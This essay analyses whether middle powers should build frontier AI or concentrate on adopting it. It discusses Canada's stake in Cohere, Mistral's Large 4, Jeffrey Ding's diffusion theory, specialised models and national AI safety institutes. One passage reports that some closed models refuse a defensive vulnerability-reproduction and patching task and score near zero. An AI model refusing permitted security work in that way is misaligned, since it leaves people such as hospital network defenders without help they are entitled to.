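# Should middle powers build frontier AI or concentrate on adopting it?

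## Middle powers and the choice between building and adopting AI

In debates about artificial intelligence, a middle power is a country with substantial industry and institutions but no developer of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. France, Canada, Japan and South Korea are the usual examples. Their finance ministries must decide whether to fund a national developer in the hope of producing a model that rivals the best American and Chinese ones, or to pay for hospitals, factories and government offices to make better use of existing models.

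On 29 October 2026, the Canadian government committed up to C$1.6 billion to an equity stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models for businesses and governments. Under the terms in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will provide the money in stages. In return, Cohere will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there, keep its headquarters and incorporation in the country, fund research partnerships and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. These conditions do not specify how capable Cohere's models must become.

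Critics of spending on frontier AI cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that nations gained from past technologies by spreading their use, regardless of who invented them. Advocates of AI sovereignty answer that a country that only adopts AI depends on suppliers who can raise prices, ration access or cut it off.

### Where the line falls

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines middle powers as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and so must govern models made by companies they can neither license nor tax. It drops any test of economic advancement, so Kenya and Nigeria qualify. That test is needed when the question is whether to build or adopt, because a country without a large industrial base has no realistic option to build.

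France and Canada are hard to classify because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train and release their own general models. Schwab and colleagues still count both countries as middle powers because, by outside estimates, neither company had trained a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. That is the threshold for a frontier model in California's Senate Bill 53.

Mistral has since released a much bigger model, Large 4, which was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Mistral gives its size as 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 49 billion are active at any one time. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that rule, reaching 10^26 operations would have taken about 340 trillion tokens, several times the largest training sets that developers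 have disclosed. Later rounds of training add to the total, but probably not enough to close the gap. Operations are a crude measure, since better methods get more capability out of the same computation, but test results, which are a fairer measure, also put Mistral behind the leaders. Both companies are best described as sub-frontier developers, meaning that they train capable general models that trail the best.

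Mistral publishes Large 4 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own computers. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. A ministry with the weights and the computers for inference can keep using a model whatever its maker later decides.

For some governments, adopting AI is already a large part of sovereign AI, which is a state's ability to obtain, run and shape AI in its own interest. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes sovereign AI strategies as ones that let a country influence, develop and deploy the technology in line with national interests. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* emphasizes control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within a country's borders. According to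 Chatham House, only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. A state could meet either description of sovereign AI without training a frontier model.

### What building takes

A developer needs chips and the electricity to run them. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres. The cluster draws 10 megawatts, which Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The Abu Dhabi cluster of Stargate, the data-centre programme in which OpenAI is a partner, has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, a hundred times as much.

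According to Chatham House, the power needed to train a frontier model doubles every year, and energy could be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the United States. It also thinks middle powers have more bargaining power in energy than in any other input. Cool climates in Canada, Sweden and Finland reduce the cost of cooling data centres, and France is building a very large AI campus with Nvidia and an Abu Dhabi state fund.

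Capital is harder for middle powers to raise. The European Union's €20 billion for a network of computing centres, the "AI Factories", is about 5 per cent of the $500 billion announced for Stargate. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. These totals are two years old and need careful interpretation. Chinese companies built most of the leading open-weight models on less than a tenth of the American figure, although established technology groups and local governments also contributed money and subsidies.

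A country can also train AI researchers and then lose them. Britain's universities and laboratories nurtured DeepMind, which Google bought for around $500 million in 2014. According to Chatham House, a steady stream of British researchers then moved to the United States or left academia, largely for better pay.

A frontier AI developer needs continuing revenue, which a one-off grant cannot supply. Rivals overtake a frontier model within months, and its developer must then pay for a successor. If a ministry finances a single training run, the developer will stay at the frontier only briefly, and then either customers or the ministry must pay for the next model.

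### What adopting takes

A country that adopts AI needs access to a model, either through a contract with its developer or by downloading open weights. A contract usually provides a better model but less secure access. In June 2026, for example, the US government temporarily ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign customers.

A country that adopts AI also needs computing for inference, and the cost grows with use. Britain's AI plan divides computing into what the state owns or allocates, what private companies own on British soil, and what foreign partners provide abroad. Few countries have much computing that the state owns or allocates. Chatham House describes most nations' cloud computing as almost entirely dependent on American providers, so even a government that buys no foreign models may still run its own on an American company's machines.

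The skills needed to use AI are a separate constraint from research talent. Indonesia has more than 280 million people and a large digital economy, but gaps in skills and literacy and middling internet access limit its use of AI. Chatham House warns that too much emphasis on research can come at the expense of deployment, which is a risk for a ministry that treats a new AI institute as an adoption policy.

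The least visible cost of adopting AI is reorganising work. A tax office that gave its staff a chatbot and left its procedures alone would probably gain little. To gain more, it would have to change how cases move through the office, who checks the model's output and who signs off. Most of the cost of such changes is staff time, spread across thousands of organisations. A finance ministry can subsidise the changes but can't make them for those organisations. Buying a stake in an AI developer may appeal to politicians partly because the money goes to one recipient and the deal has a signing date.

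### Who leads, and where Mistral and Cohere stand

As of December 2026, the most capable models on sale come from three American-owned developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) writes that the United States and China also have a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment.

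Mistral's Large 4 is the strongest general model from outside the United States and China. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported in early October that the preview version already held this position, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Three more weeks of training then raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 per cent. This is level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 but below Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which scores 60.9 per cent.

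Large 4 does better still in computer security. On a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it, Mistral reports 82 per cent, the highest score of any model, partly because several closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refuse the task and score near zero. A hospital defending its network might reasonably care more about the refusals than about overall rank. However, the preview cost over four times as much per task as open models of similar intelligence. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, a newsletter review written after the full release, places the model "mid-pack".

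Investors are more enthusiastic. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced in September 2026 that the company had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest equity round by any European technology company. Samsung Electronics led the round, and the investors included Luxembourg and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. The announcement mentions more than 125 large corporate customers but gives no revenue figure.

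Cohere is less of a contender for the frontier. It sells language models along with smaller systems for search, translation and reading documents, and it mainly promises customers control over where their data goes. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts its 2025 revenue at $240 million. By October 2026 the company was seeking to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *'Frontier fatalism'*. Its annual recurring revenue had grown by more than 165 per cent in the year to September, and it had 300 customers.

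Even so, Canada's stake of up to about US$1.14 billion is nearly five times Cohere's 2025 revenue. Cohere's valuation before the new investment was $20.5 billion, about 85 times that revenue. The company may well grow enough to justify that valuation, but for now investors and taxpayers, rather than customers, are paying for its next models.

### The strategies on offer

Winter-Levy lists five courses that governments and analysts have advocated. The most familiar is building national models. Canada's investment in Cohere is the clearest case of 2026, although Cohere does not have to reach the frontier to satisfy its new shareholder.

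A second option is for allies to pool their money. The closest example is in Europe, where the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's September funding round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Companies have gone further than governments. In the same month, Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval. Cohere expects the combined firm to have more than 1,000 staff and headquarters in both Berlin and Toronto. Both ventures are small compared with a frontier model owned jointly by allied states, which remains a proposal and is estimated to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

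Other countries might do better to look for a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that others need and cannot easily replace. Winter-Levy considers this valuable almost regardless of how technology develops. One example is Taiwan's investment in semiconductors, which dates from the early 1980s, so a country that starts today should expect to wait years for results. Some middle powers already hold such positions. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, and South Korea has Samsung, which makes memory chips. ASML led Mistral's previous funding round, and Samsung led the latest.

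Leicht and Ball, the best-known advocates of faster adoption, argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Singapore comes close to this in practice. Its Smart Nation initiative, which predates the current models, uses AI in health care, housing and immigration control, and the country works with Amazon's cloud business to spread AI among firms.

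The fifth option is to bet on new technical directions. If a different kind of AI or hardware displaced today's methods, the current leaders' advantage would shrink. This is the hardest of the five options to budget for. Winter-Levy's comparison of middle powers' investments covers supply-chain leverage, sovereign models, adoption and talent, but has no category for such bets.

Another option Chatham House recommends is to align with one of the two superpowers. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, by hosting OpenAI's first international Stargate site. Alignment gives a country advanced technology quickly and without the full cost of developing it, but Chatham House cautions that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

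### A question of shares

Hardly any government only builds AI or only adopts it. Singapore, the prime example of an adopter, also develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages. South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants "full-stack" control, with no critical part controlled from abroad. Japan has signed agreements with Nvidia that cover both domestic development and faster adoption, partly because its working population is shrinking. Canada has a stake in Cohere and runs a fund that helps pay for access to computing, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, speaks of "our ability to build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms".

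Spending on building AI and spending on adopting it also overlap. Mistral trained Large 4 and served its preview from the same data centres, so a subsidy for them would have counted first as building and then as adoption. Cohere's C$1.7 billion of Canadian computing could count as either. National totals for "sovereign AI" are therefore a poor measure of how much a country is spending to reach the frontier.

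Government accounts also record the two kinds of spending differently. Shares in Cohere are an asset that Canada can sell, at a profit or a loss, whereas a grant to retrain nurses is an expense, and any return comes years later as higher output and tax revenue. A ministry that looks only at its balance sheet will tend to favour the developer. It needs to compare what the next billion would add in each use, which for adoption depends on how much of the gain from a new technology goes to the countries that use it well.

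## Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory and whether it applies to middle powers

The main evidence that a new technology rewards the countries that use it well comes from Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) and an article of the same year, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*. Ding was writing about great powers, and wanted to know how past industrial revolutions changed which country led the world economy and what that implied for the United States and China. Applying his answer to Canada or South Korea requires several more inferences, some weaker than others.

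### Two theories of technological leadership

Leading-sector theory, the older view, holds that nations rise by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who attributes past hegemony to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The standard examples are British cotton textiles in the first industrial revolution, German chemicals in the second and Japanese consumer electronics in the late twentieth century. On this view, a government should back its best scientists and firms and keep their inventions from leaking abroad.

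Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and prompt further inventions. In ECIPE's podcast interview *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), he explains that the two theories differ first on timing. A leading sector brings benefits almost immediately, while a general-purpose technology takes decades because each industry must first change its own processes. American factories at first used electric motors to drive whole groups of machines, much as steam engines had. Electricity transformed the factories only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

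The theories also differ on when a country gains its advantage from a technology. In leading-sector theory the advantage comes at invention, whereas Ding argues that it comes during diffusion, as use of the technology spreads across the economy, so a country can pull ahead with technology invented elsewhere. Leading-sector theory also predicts growth in one or two industries, while Ding predicts it in many. Historians can test these predictions with economic statistics, which would show an early surge in a few industries if leading-sector theory is right and later, broader growth if Ding is.

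The theories differ on which schools matter most. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education, training and professional bodies that widen the supply of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. He cares more about the number of competent engineers than the brilliance of the best. In a June 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he described the skill level he has in mind for AI as that of a developer who can take a freely available model, train it further on an industry's data and show how a company could use it. He also looks for institutions that carry this knowledge from one industry to another, such as Germany's Fraunhofer institutes for applied research. By one of his counts, the United States has 159 universities that meet a low standard for training AI engineers, and China has 29.

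### How the United States overtook Britain

In Ding's second case, which runs from 1870 to the First World War, the United States overtook Britain in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used), but Germany never did. This is a problem for leading-sector theory, because German firms made over 85 per cent of the world's dyestuffs, a key product of the most science-based industry of the time, and Americans went to German universities for doctorates in chemistry.

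In his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, which preceded the book, Ding (2021) gives most of the credit for the American rise to machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. With accurate machine tools, a factory can make parts so alike that workers can assemble them without filing each one to fit. American gun-makers pioneered this method, and makers of sewing machines and bicycles later took it up. Electricity and chemicals, the more obvious explanations, spread too late to account for the rise, since he finds that both were still in the early stages of diffusion in 1900.

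British machine tools were better than American ones, but American manufacturers used more machine tools. By 1907, American machine intensity, a measure of industry's use of machinery, was more than twice the level in either Britain or Germany.

Ding attributes the difference to the supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. The United States had 6 engineering schools in 1862 and 126 in 1917, including land-grant colleges, which the states financed from gifts of federal land. Similarly, while Germany dominated dyes, American schools such as MIT developed the discipline of chemical engineering from the steps common to many chemical processes. Its methods spread to petroleum and food preservation.

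The case is good evidence that a country can lead in productivity without leading in invention, but weaker evidence that the schools were responsible. The United States also had a continental market, plentiful raw materials and expensive labour, all of which gave manufacturers reasons to mechanise. Ding accepts that he cannot isolate technology from other causes over such long periods, and relies on evidence within each case about when and how the changes happened. A smaller country should worry most about market size, since interchangeable parts are most profitable in long production runs. Adopting AI may depend less on a large home market, because a Canadian hospital can rent the same model as an American one.

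### Britain, Japan and a larger sample

Ding credits Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution mainly to iron machinery, and plays down cotton and heroic inventors such as James Watt. He argues that the machinery spread through many industries because Britain had more mechanics with a working knowledge of applied mechanics, which many learned at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes. The Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery took off, but Dutch industry used the machinery less, which counts against cheap coal as a rival explanation.

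In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States as the leading economy. Instead, Japanese productivity growth fell from 2.4 per cent a year in 1983–91 to 0.2 per cent in the 1990s, while computers spread more widely through the American economy. Ding points to the larger American supply of software engineers, many of them recruited from abroad. The collapse of Japan's property and stock-market bubble probably also explains part of the slump. Either way, dominance in new industries did not prevent the slump, which is a problem for leading-sector theory.

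A finance ministry cannot calculate a rate of return from this evidence. Ding chose periods in which a technological revolution coincided with a real or expected change in the leading economic power, because he wanted to trace how one led to the other. He states in his thesis that he is not estimating an average effect.

The book also includes a statistical test on a broader set of countries, comparing their skill infrastructure in software engineering with how far they had computerised. Countries with stronger training tended to use computers more, which supports the theory. Of all Ding's evidence, this test extends furthest beyond the great powers. However, it measures only computerisation, so it tests whether skills help a technology spread, not how much richer or more powerful the country then becomes.

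### What the reviewers objected to

In October 2025, *Asia Policy* published a roundtable on the book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). Drezner objected that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only afterwards, which makes the theory a poor guide to policy. Ding replied that researchers can spot candidates early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary. His earlier essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, cited a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to qualify as a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain, so Drezner's objection is now much weaker for AI.

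Drezner's complaint that the book leaves out politics is harder to answer. If the gains take decades to arrive, the ministers who funded the policies will have left office by then. Ding agreed that the question needs more work, and said that diffusion policies benefit scattered groups, while support for a leading sector benefits a narrower group. He suggested that decentralised education systems might adapt better, but left the political question for politicians to resolve. Middle powers face the same imbalance when they choose between one national developer, which can lobby for itself, and thousands of organisations that would each gain a little from better training.

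Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether reliance on foreign platforms and standards could hold diffusion back. Ding's book concentrates on domestic institutions, and his reply discusses domestic politics, the Japanese case and the theory's use to policymakers but does not answer their question. That question may be minor for a great power, but it is close to the main issue for a country that rents its models from abroad.

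David Kang gave a simpler explanation for Japan, which was that it had far fewer people than the United States and so was never likely to catch up in total output. Ding replied that his measure combines economic size with efficiency, and that Japan was a real challenger on both. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. Kang's explanation also doesn't account for the fall in Japan's productivity growth, since its population had not suddenly shrunk. Kang is right that good adoption cannot turn a small country into the world's leading economy, but few middle powers have that goal.

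### The argument for middle powers

To get from Ding's history to the advice that a middle power should adopt AI and leave the frontier to others, one needs five premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads slowly.
2. The gains from such a technology go mainly to the countries that use it well.
3. This also holds for states too small to lead the world economy.
4. Adopters can count on access to the technology.
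5. Spending on frontier models does not itself help a country adopt AI.

Ding argues directly for the first two. Access depends on suppliers and foreign governments, and his cases provide little evidence about it because the great powers he studied could mostly build or copy the machines they needed.

### How fast AI turns into output

Slow diffusion gives countries behind the frontier time to train people. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding contrasts this "diffusion marathon" with an "innovation sprint", in which the first country to reach artificial general intelligence gains a permanent lead. If AI development is more like the sprint, a country that waits for the technology to mature could be too late.

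Electricity is the usual example of a technology that spread slowly. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, notes that electrification became widespread only decades after the generator of 1871. Ding estimates that electricity took four decades to raise American productivity. He dates the current wave of AI from 2012, when an image-recognition system called AlexNet outperformed older methods, so the same delay would put the gains in about 2052. His own forecast, given to ECIPE, is less exact. He said that the delay had probably shrunk "a little bit" since earlier revolutions and that he expected no huge effect on productivity before 2030.

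Software is a good place to look for a delay, because AI is unusually strong at coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the same in the wider economy. They think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

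There are also good reasons to expect AI to spread through the economy faster than electricity did. More than a billion people now use it through computers and networks they already had, whereas homes had to be wired for electricity. The 30 per cent rise in software releases is small compared with the rise in coding, but it is large for an industry's output a few years after new tools arrive.

Wei and Solingen raise the possibility that AI could do part of the work of its own diffusion. Coding agents can now do much of what Ding expects of an ordinary AI engineer, including adapting a model to a company's data and building a trial system. If these agents keep improving, a shortage of engineers will hold countries back less than it did in Ding's historical cases, and skill infrastructure will matter less, though a hospital, for example, would still have to reorganise its work.

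Counts of users overstate how far AI has spread. Ding told UBS that he discounts surveys in which 90 per cent of firms say they use AI, and looks instead at whom firms hire and how much text their models process. He also cites Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2015), who found that innovations now reach the leading firms in different countries sooner, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their economies has widened. AI seems to be following the same pattern.

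The premise therefore needs amending, since AI is spreading faster than electricity did, even though organisations are still slow to turn it into output. This makes adoption more urgent for a middle power, because a country that starts late may not have the decades to catch up that Ding's historical cases suggest.

### Who keeps the gains

Ding's cases best support the claim that good users gain more than inventors, but AI differs from machine tools in how people pay for it. A nineteenth-century manufacturer who bought a British lathe paid once and kept whatever extra it produced. A company that uses a frontier model through its developer pays for every query, so the developer can take a share of the gain for as long as the company stays. Competition between developers, and from open-weight models, limits that share. The claim looks sound while that competition lasts, but less so if one or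 two developers pull far ahead.

Ding compares great powers by which one led in productivity, and by that test Germany lost. But a middle power might be happy with what Germany achieved: a prosperous economy and a dominant position in one valuable export industry.

### Whether the theory holds for smaller states

In his thesis, Ding limits his findings to great powers at the technological frontier. He notes that what helps a country catch up may differ from what helps it forge ahead. He also notes that even technologically advanced small states may differ from large ones, because a big economy can diversify more easily. One successful industry can also make up a much larger share of a small economy. Taiwan's semiconductor industry is an example, and it fits leading-sector theory better than his diffusion theory.

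The book's statistical test includes countries that are not great powers, but it only examines whether training helps a technology spread. In *Research*, a list of his publications as of spring 2026, Ding describes the book as exploring how far the theory generalises, but he lists no later work that applies it to smaller states. One working paper on the list compares how China, India and Japan judge their technological dependence, which is a different question. The South China Morning Post interview is about the United States and China, as is most of the UBS interview.

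Ding's comments to ECIPE about Europe come closest to applying his theory to middle powers. If Europe cared only about productivity, he said, its lack of technology giants would not matter so long as it adopted AI faster and more intensively than others. But he said that he had not reviewed all the European data, and that Europe also had to weigh its technological autonomy. Europe as a whole also has the economic size of a great power, unlike a middle power such as France.

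Some of the evidence applies to middle powers. Japan and Britain, two of Ding's great powers, are middle powers today, and Japan's trouble in the 1990s is a fair warning to any country better at making new technology than at using it. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle studied firms in 15 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and found that advanced technologies tend to build on simpler enabling ones. That fits Ding's picture of gradual, cumulative adoption, and most of those countries are not great powers. It is therefore reasonable to expect wide adoption to raise productivity in Canada or South Korea. Ding's history gives much less support to the claim that such countries gain little from pioneering in a single industry.

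### Whether building helps adoption

Ding grants that a country can be good at both pioneering a technology and absorbing it, and he considers the United States ahead in both. People who build AI models understand other people's models better, and they take that knowledge to banks, factories and ministries when they change jobs. Japan shows that pioneering does not guarantee diffusion, and the American machine-tool industry shows that diffusion does not require the best inventions, but neither case rules out that pioneering helps.

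A national developer may also slow diffusion by hiring the engineers whom hospitals and manufacturers need. Whether it speeds or slows diffusion overall probably depends on what it spends money on. A frontier training run requires heavy spending on chips and electricity, which doesn't build anyone's skills. A sub-frontier developer that sends engineers to work with its customers looks more like the Fraunhofer institutes Ding discusses.

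The premise that frontier spending does not help adoption is too strong. The case for adoption needs only the weaker claim that such spending is an expensive way to spread skills, which is easier to believe. For instance, the 1,000 technical jobs that Cohere has promised Canada would spread skills mainly if many of those engineers later left for other Canadian employers.

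## The case for adoption, specialised models and safety work

Most people who advise middle powers against building frontier AI recommend some mix of wider adoption, specialised models and AI safety work. They often present the mix as one strategy, but each part funds different people. An adoption programme pays for training and for changes inside hospitals, firms and ministries. Specialised models need data and a few good engineering teams, while safety work needs researchers who can test other people's models. A government could do any one of these well and neglect the others.

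### Adopting AI faster

Leicht and Ball point out that middle powers, unlike the poorest countries, have working economies and bureaucracies and so "have something to transform". They want governments to rebuild public administration around AI and help industry do the same, but they leave much of the programme as open questions. One is how to support citizens if AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. In raising this question, they concede that some of the gain from adoption may leave the country, which complicates their case. Forethought, a research organisation, is more hopeful, arguing that most of the other inputs AI needs are outside the United States, so most of the added output should be produced outside it too.

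A more concrete plan appears in RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary that three guest contributors wrote for the London defence think tank. They propose a partnership between Britain and Canada with five parts:

1. A jointly funded accelerator for defence AI that is close to use.
2. Shared procurement, standards and verification.
3. Joint testing and evaluation of AI systems.
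4. Shared military testbeds and war games.
5. A visa and exchange scheme for AI specialists, with higher civil service pay in Canada to attract them.

The accelerator would measure success by deployed, interoperable systems rather than studies and workshops. Of the five parts, shared procurement and standards would probably help civilian users most, because a larger customer gets better terms and a Canadian firm could sell in Britain without a second certification. But none of the five pays a hospital or a shipyard to reorganise its work, although RUSI names health care and shipbuilding among the areas where AI would help.

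Leicht and Ball set no numerical target for adoption. Governments tend to quote Microsoft's quarterly estimates of use by country. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used generative AI, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimates. The rate was 64.3 per cent in Singapore, 40.6 per cent in South Korea and 24.7 per cent in Japan. The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0 per cent.

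Singapore has no frontier lab, yet its adoption rate is almost twice the American one. Singapore is a rich city-state, so France is a fairer comparison. In the first quarter France's rate was 47.8 per cent, against 31.3 per cent in the United States. A country doesn't need to build frontier models for its people to use them, and Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reached the same conclusion about the American ranking.

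The link between these rates and output is less clear. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It estimates this from data on Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. A pupil who asked a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who runs coding agents all day, so France could rank above the United States even if American firms gained far more from AI.

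Surveys of firms rank countries differently from Microsoft's measure. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, and the OECD's figure for its members was about the same. Denmark led the EU with 42 per cent, but ranked 22nd on Microsoft's measure in early 2026, one place behind the United States. Neither the surveys nor Microsoft's measure covers productivity. To measure it, a ministry would have to compare the output of similar firms or offices, such as cases closed or goods shipped, before and after they changed how they work.

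### Specialised models

A specialised model does one kind of work, such as forecasting weather or reading medical scans. Its developer often starts from an open-weight general model and continues training it on text from the field, such as maintenance records, scientific papers or newspapers in one language. The developer then trains it on a smaller set of examples with correct answers from specialists, and tests it on cases that were not in the training data. Many companies skip the retraining and connect a general model to a searchable store of their own documents, which is cheaper and easier to update. In the sciences, developers may instead train a model from scratch on measurements.

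Each of these methods works best for whoever holds the data, so the idea appeals to countries with old industries. Leicht used to dismiss "industrial AI" as uninspiring but now accepts that Europe has the data and expertise for it, according to his critic Caffarra (2026) in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. Britain's Sovereign AI unit invests much like a venture capital fund and has put money into Isomorphic Labs. The Bennett School (2026) in Cambridge says the aim is to cultivate Britain's advantage in AI for drug design. Isomorphic belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, so Britain may get the laboratory and the jobs while much of the profit goes abroad.

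Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the technology company Infosys and led the creation of India's digital identity system, argued in 2024 that India should leave building large language models to Silicon Valley companies that can spend billions. He said India could use their models to generate training data and then quickly build small models of its own. This approach makes more sense for India than for France, because India has many languages with little text online and hundreds of millions of people who could not pay for a frontier subscription. It would succeed if, for example, a farmer could get a correct answer in Bhojpuri at a price the state can afford.

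Weather forecasting shows what a specialised model can do in daily use. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body based in England, began running its own AI model, trained on decades of weather records, alongside its conventional one. In *ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational* (2025), the centre reported that the AI model beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. The AI model still needs the conventional system to work out the current state of the atmosphere, from which each forecast starts. A group of mostly middle powers could build the AI model without a frontier lab largely because they had spent decades collecting the data.

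Models built for a particular language are a riskier speciality, because newer general models may overtake them. On a test of general knowledge, the gap between scores in English and Japanese fell from 20 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 with GPT-4o, according to Microsoft. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other. AI use in South Korea rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, so it has an interest in crediting the rise to GPT-5's better Korean, but the test scores support that explanation. A ministry that funded a Korean model in 2023 because foreign models wrote poor Korean would have lost most of its reason for doing so within two years.

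The objection is weaker where the data is private or isn't text, as with factory sensors or patient scans, because the developers of general models can't simply download it. Even there, a ministry would do better to fund data collection and test design than any particular model, because a team that still has the data can use it to retrain a better base model when one appears.

### Testing other people's models

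Safety work includes testing, assurance and setting standards. Testers look for dangerous abilities in a model, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and try to break its safeguards. Assurance gives a buyer independent evidence that a system does what its seller promises, much as an audit does for accounts. Standards set out which tests count and what result is good enough. A country that specialises in this work would pay for researchers, computing and secure facilities, and it would succeed if developers fixed what its testers found and other countries adopted its methods.

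RUSI wants Canada to work with Britain on this. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly proposes that the EU invest heavily in safety science and promote its code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global baseline. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the code.

Britain has gone furthest in safety work. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government task force with £100 million, and RUSI describes it as a "start-up within government", able to pay more than ordinary civil service salaries. Its staff have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and they publish Inspect, a free software toolkit that outside researchers use for their own tests. In 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, some of which led to engineering fixes. Few middle powers have changed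 a frontier model, and Britain did so for far less than a training run costs.

The influence depends on access, however. The institute obtained its early access through voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes its findings can give it less access next time. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had yet to let the institute test new models before release. Its testers can study open-weight models and anything on public sale without permission, but only once those models are already in use.

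The EU relies on law instead. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Developers accept such terms because the European market is large. Canada alone would have trouble imposing them, so it has good reason to pool its testers with Britain's. Good testers also help a country that only adopts AI, since its ministries need to know which foreign models they can trust with patient records.

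### Why catching up may be futile

All three proposals assume that a middle power can't reach the frontier at a reasonable price. Leicht makes the fullest case for this in *Import Imperatives*. The computing that matters in a given year comes from data centres that companies decided to build some years earlier. The most ambitious projects in middle powers promise to match the previous year's American capacity, which will have grown further by the time they finish. Leicht doubts that a new technical approach would remove this disadvantage, because the search for one also benefits from scale, and the leading labs have introduced several without losing their lead.

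He is almost as doubtful about sub-frontier developers such as Mistral and Cohere. Following the leaders costs more as the leaders spend more, yet most of the revenue may go to whoever is in front. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a developer that does all its own research spends nearly as much as the leaders and still ends up a few months behind, while one that copies the leaders relies on them to keep releasing models it can study, which they may stop doing.

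His political argument is even better. A national champion fails slowly, because a minister who has invested a few hundred million and hears from the company that things are going well will be tempted to wait another year before trying anything else. Governments also tend to protect these investments with tax privileges, procurement rules and heavier regulation of foreign products. For example, Leicht says French civil servants spend the first five minutes of each meeting trying to log into a domestic substitute for Zoom before giving up and using the telephone. If a government forced inferior AI on its hospitals and manufacturers in the same way, it would do much more harm.

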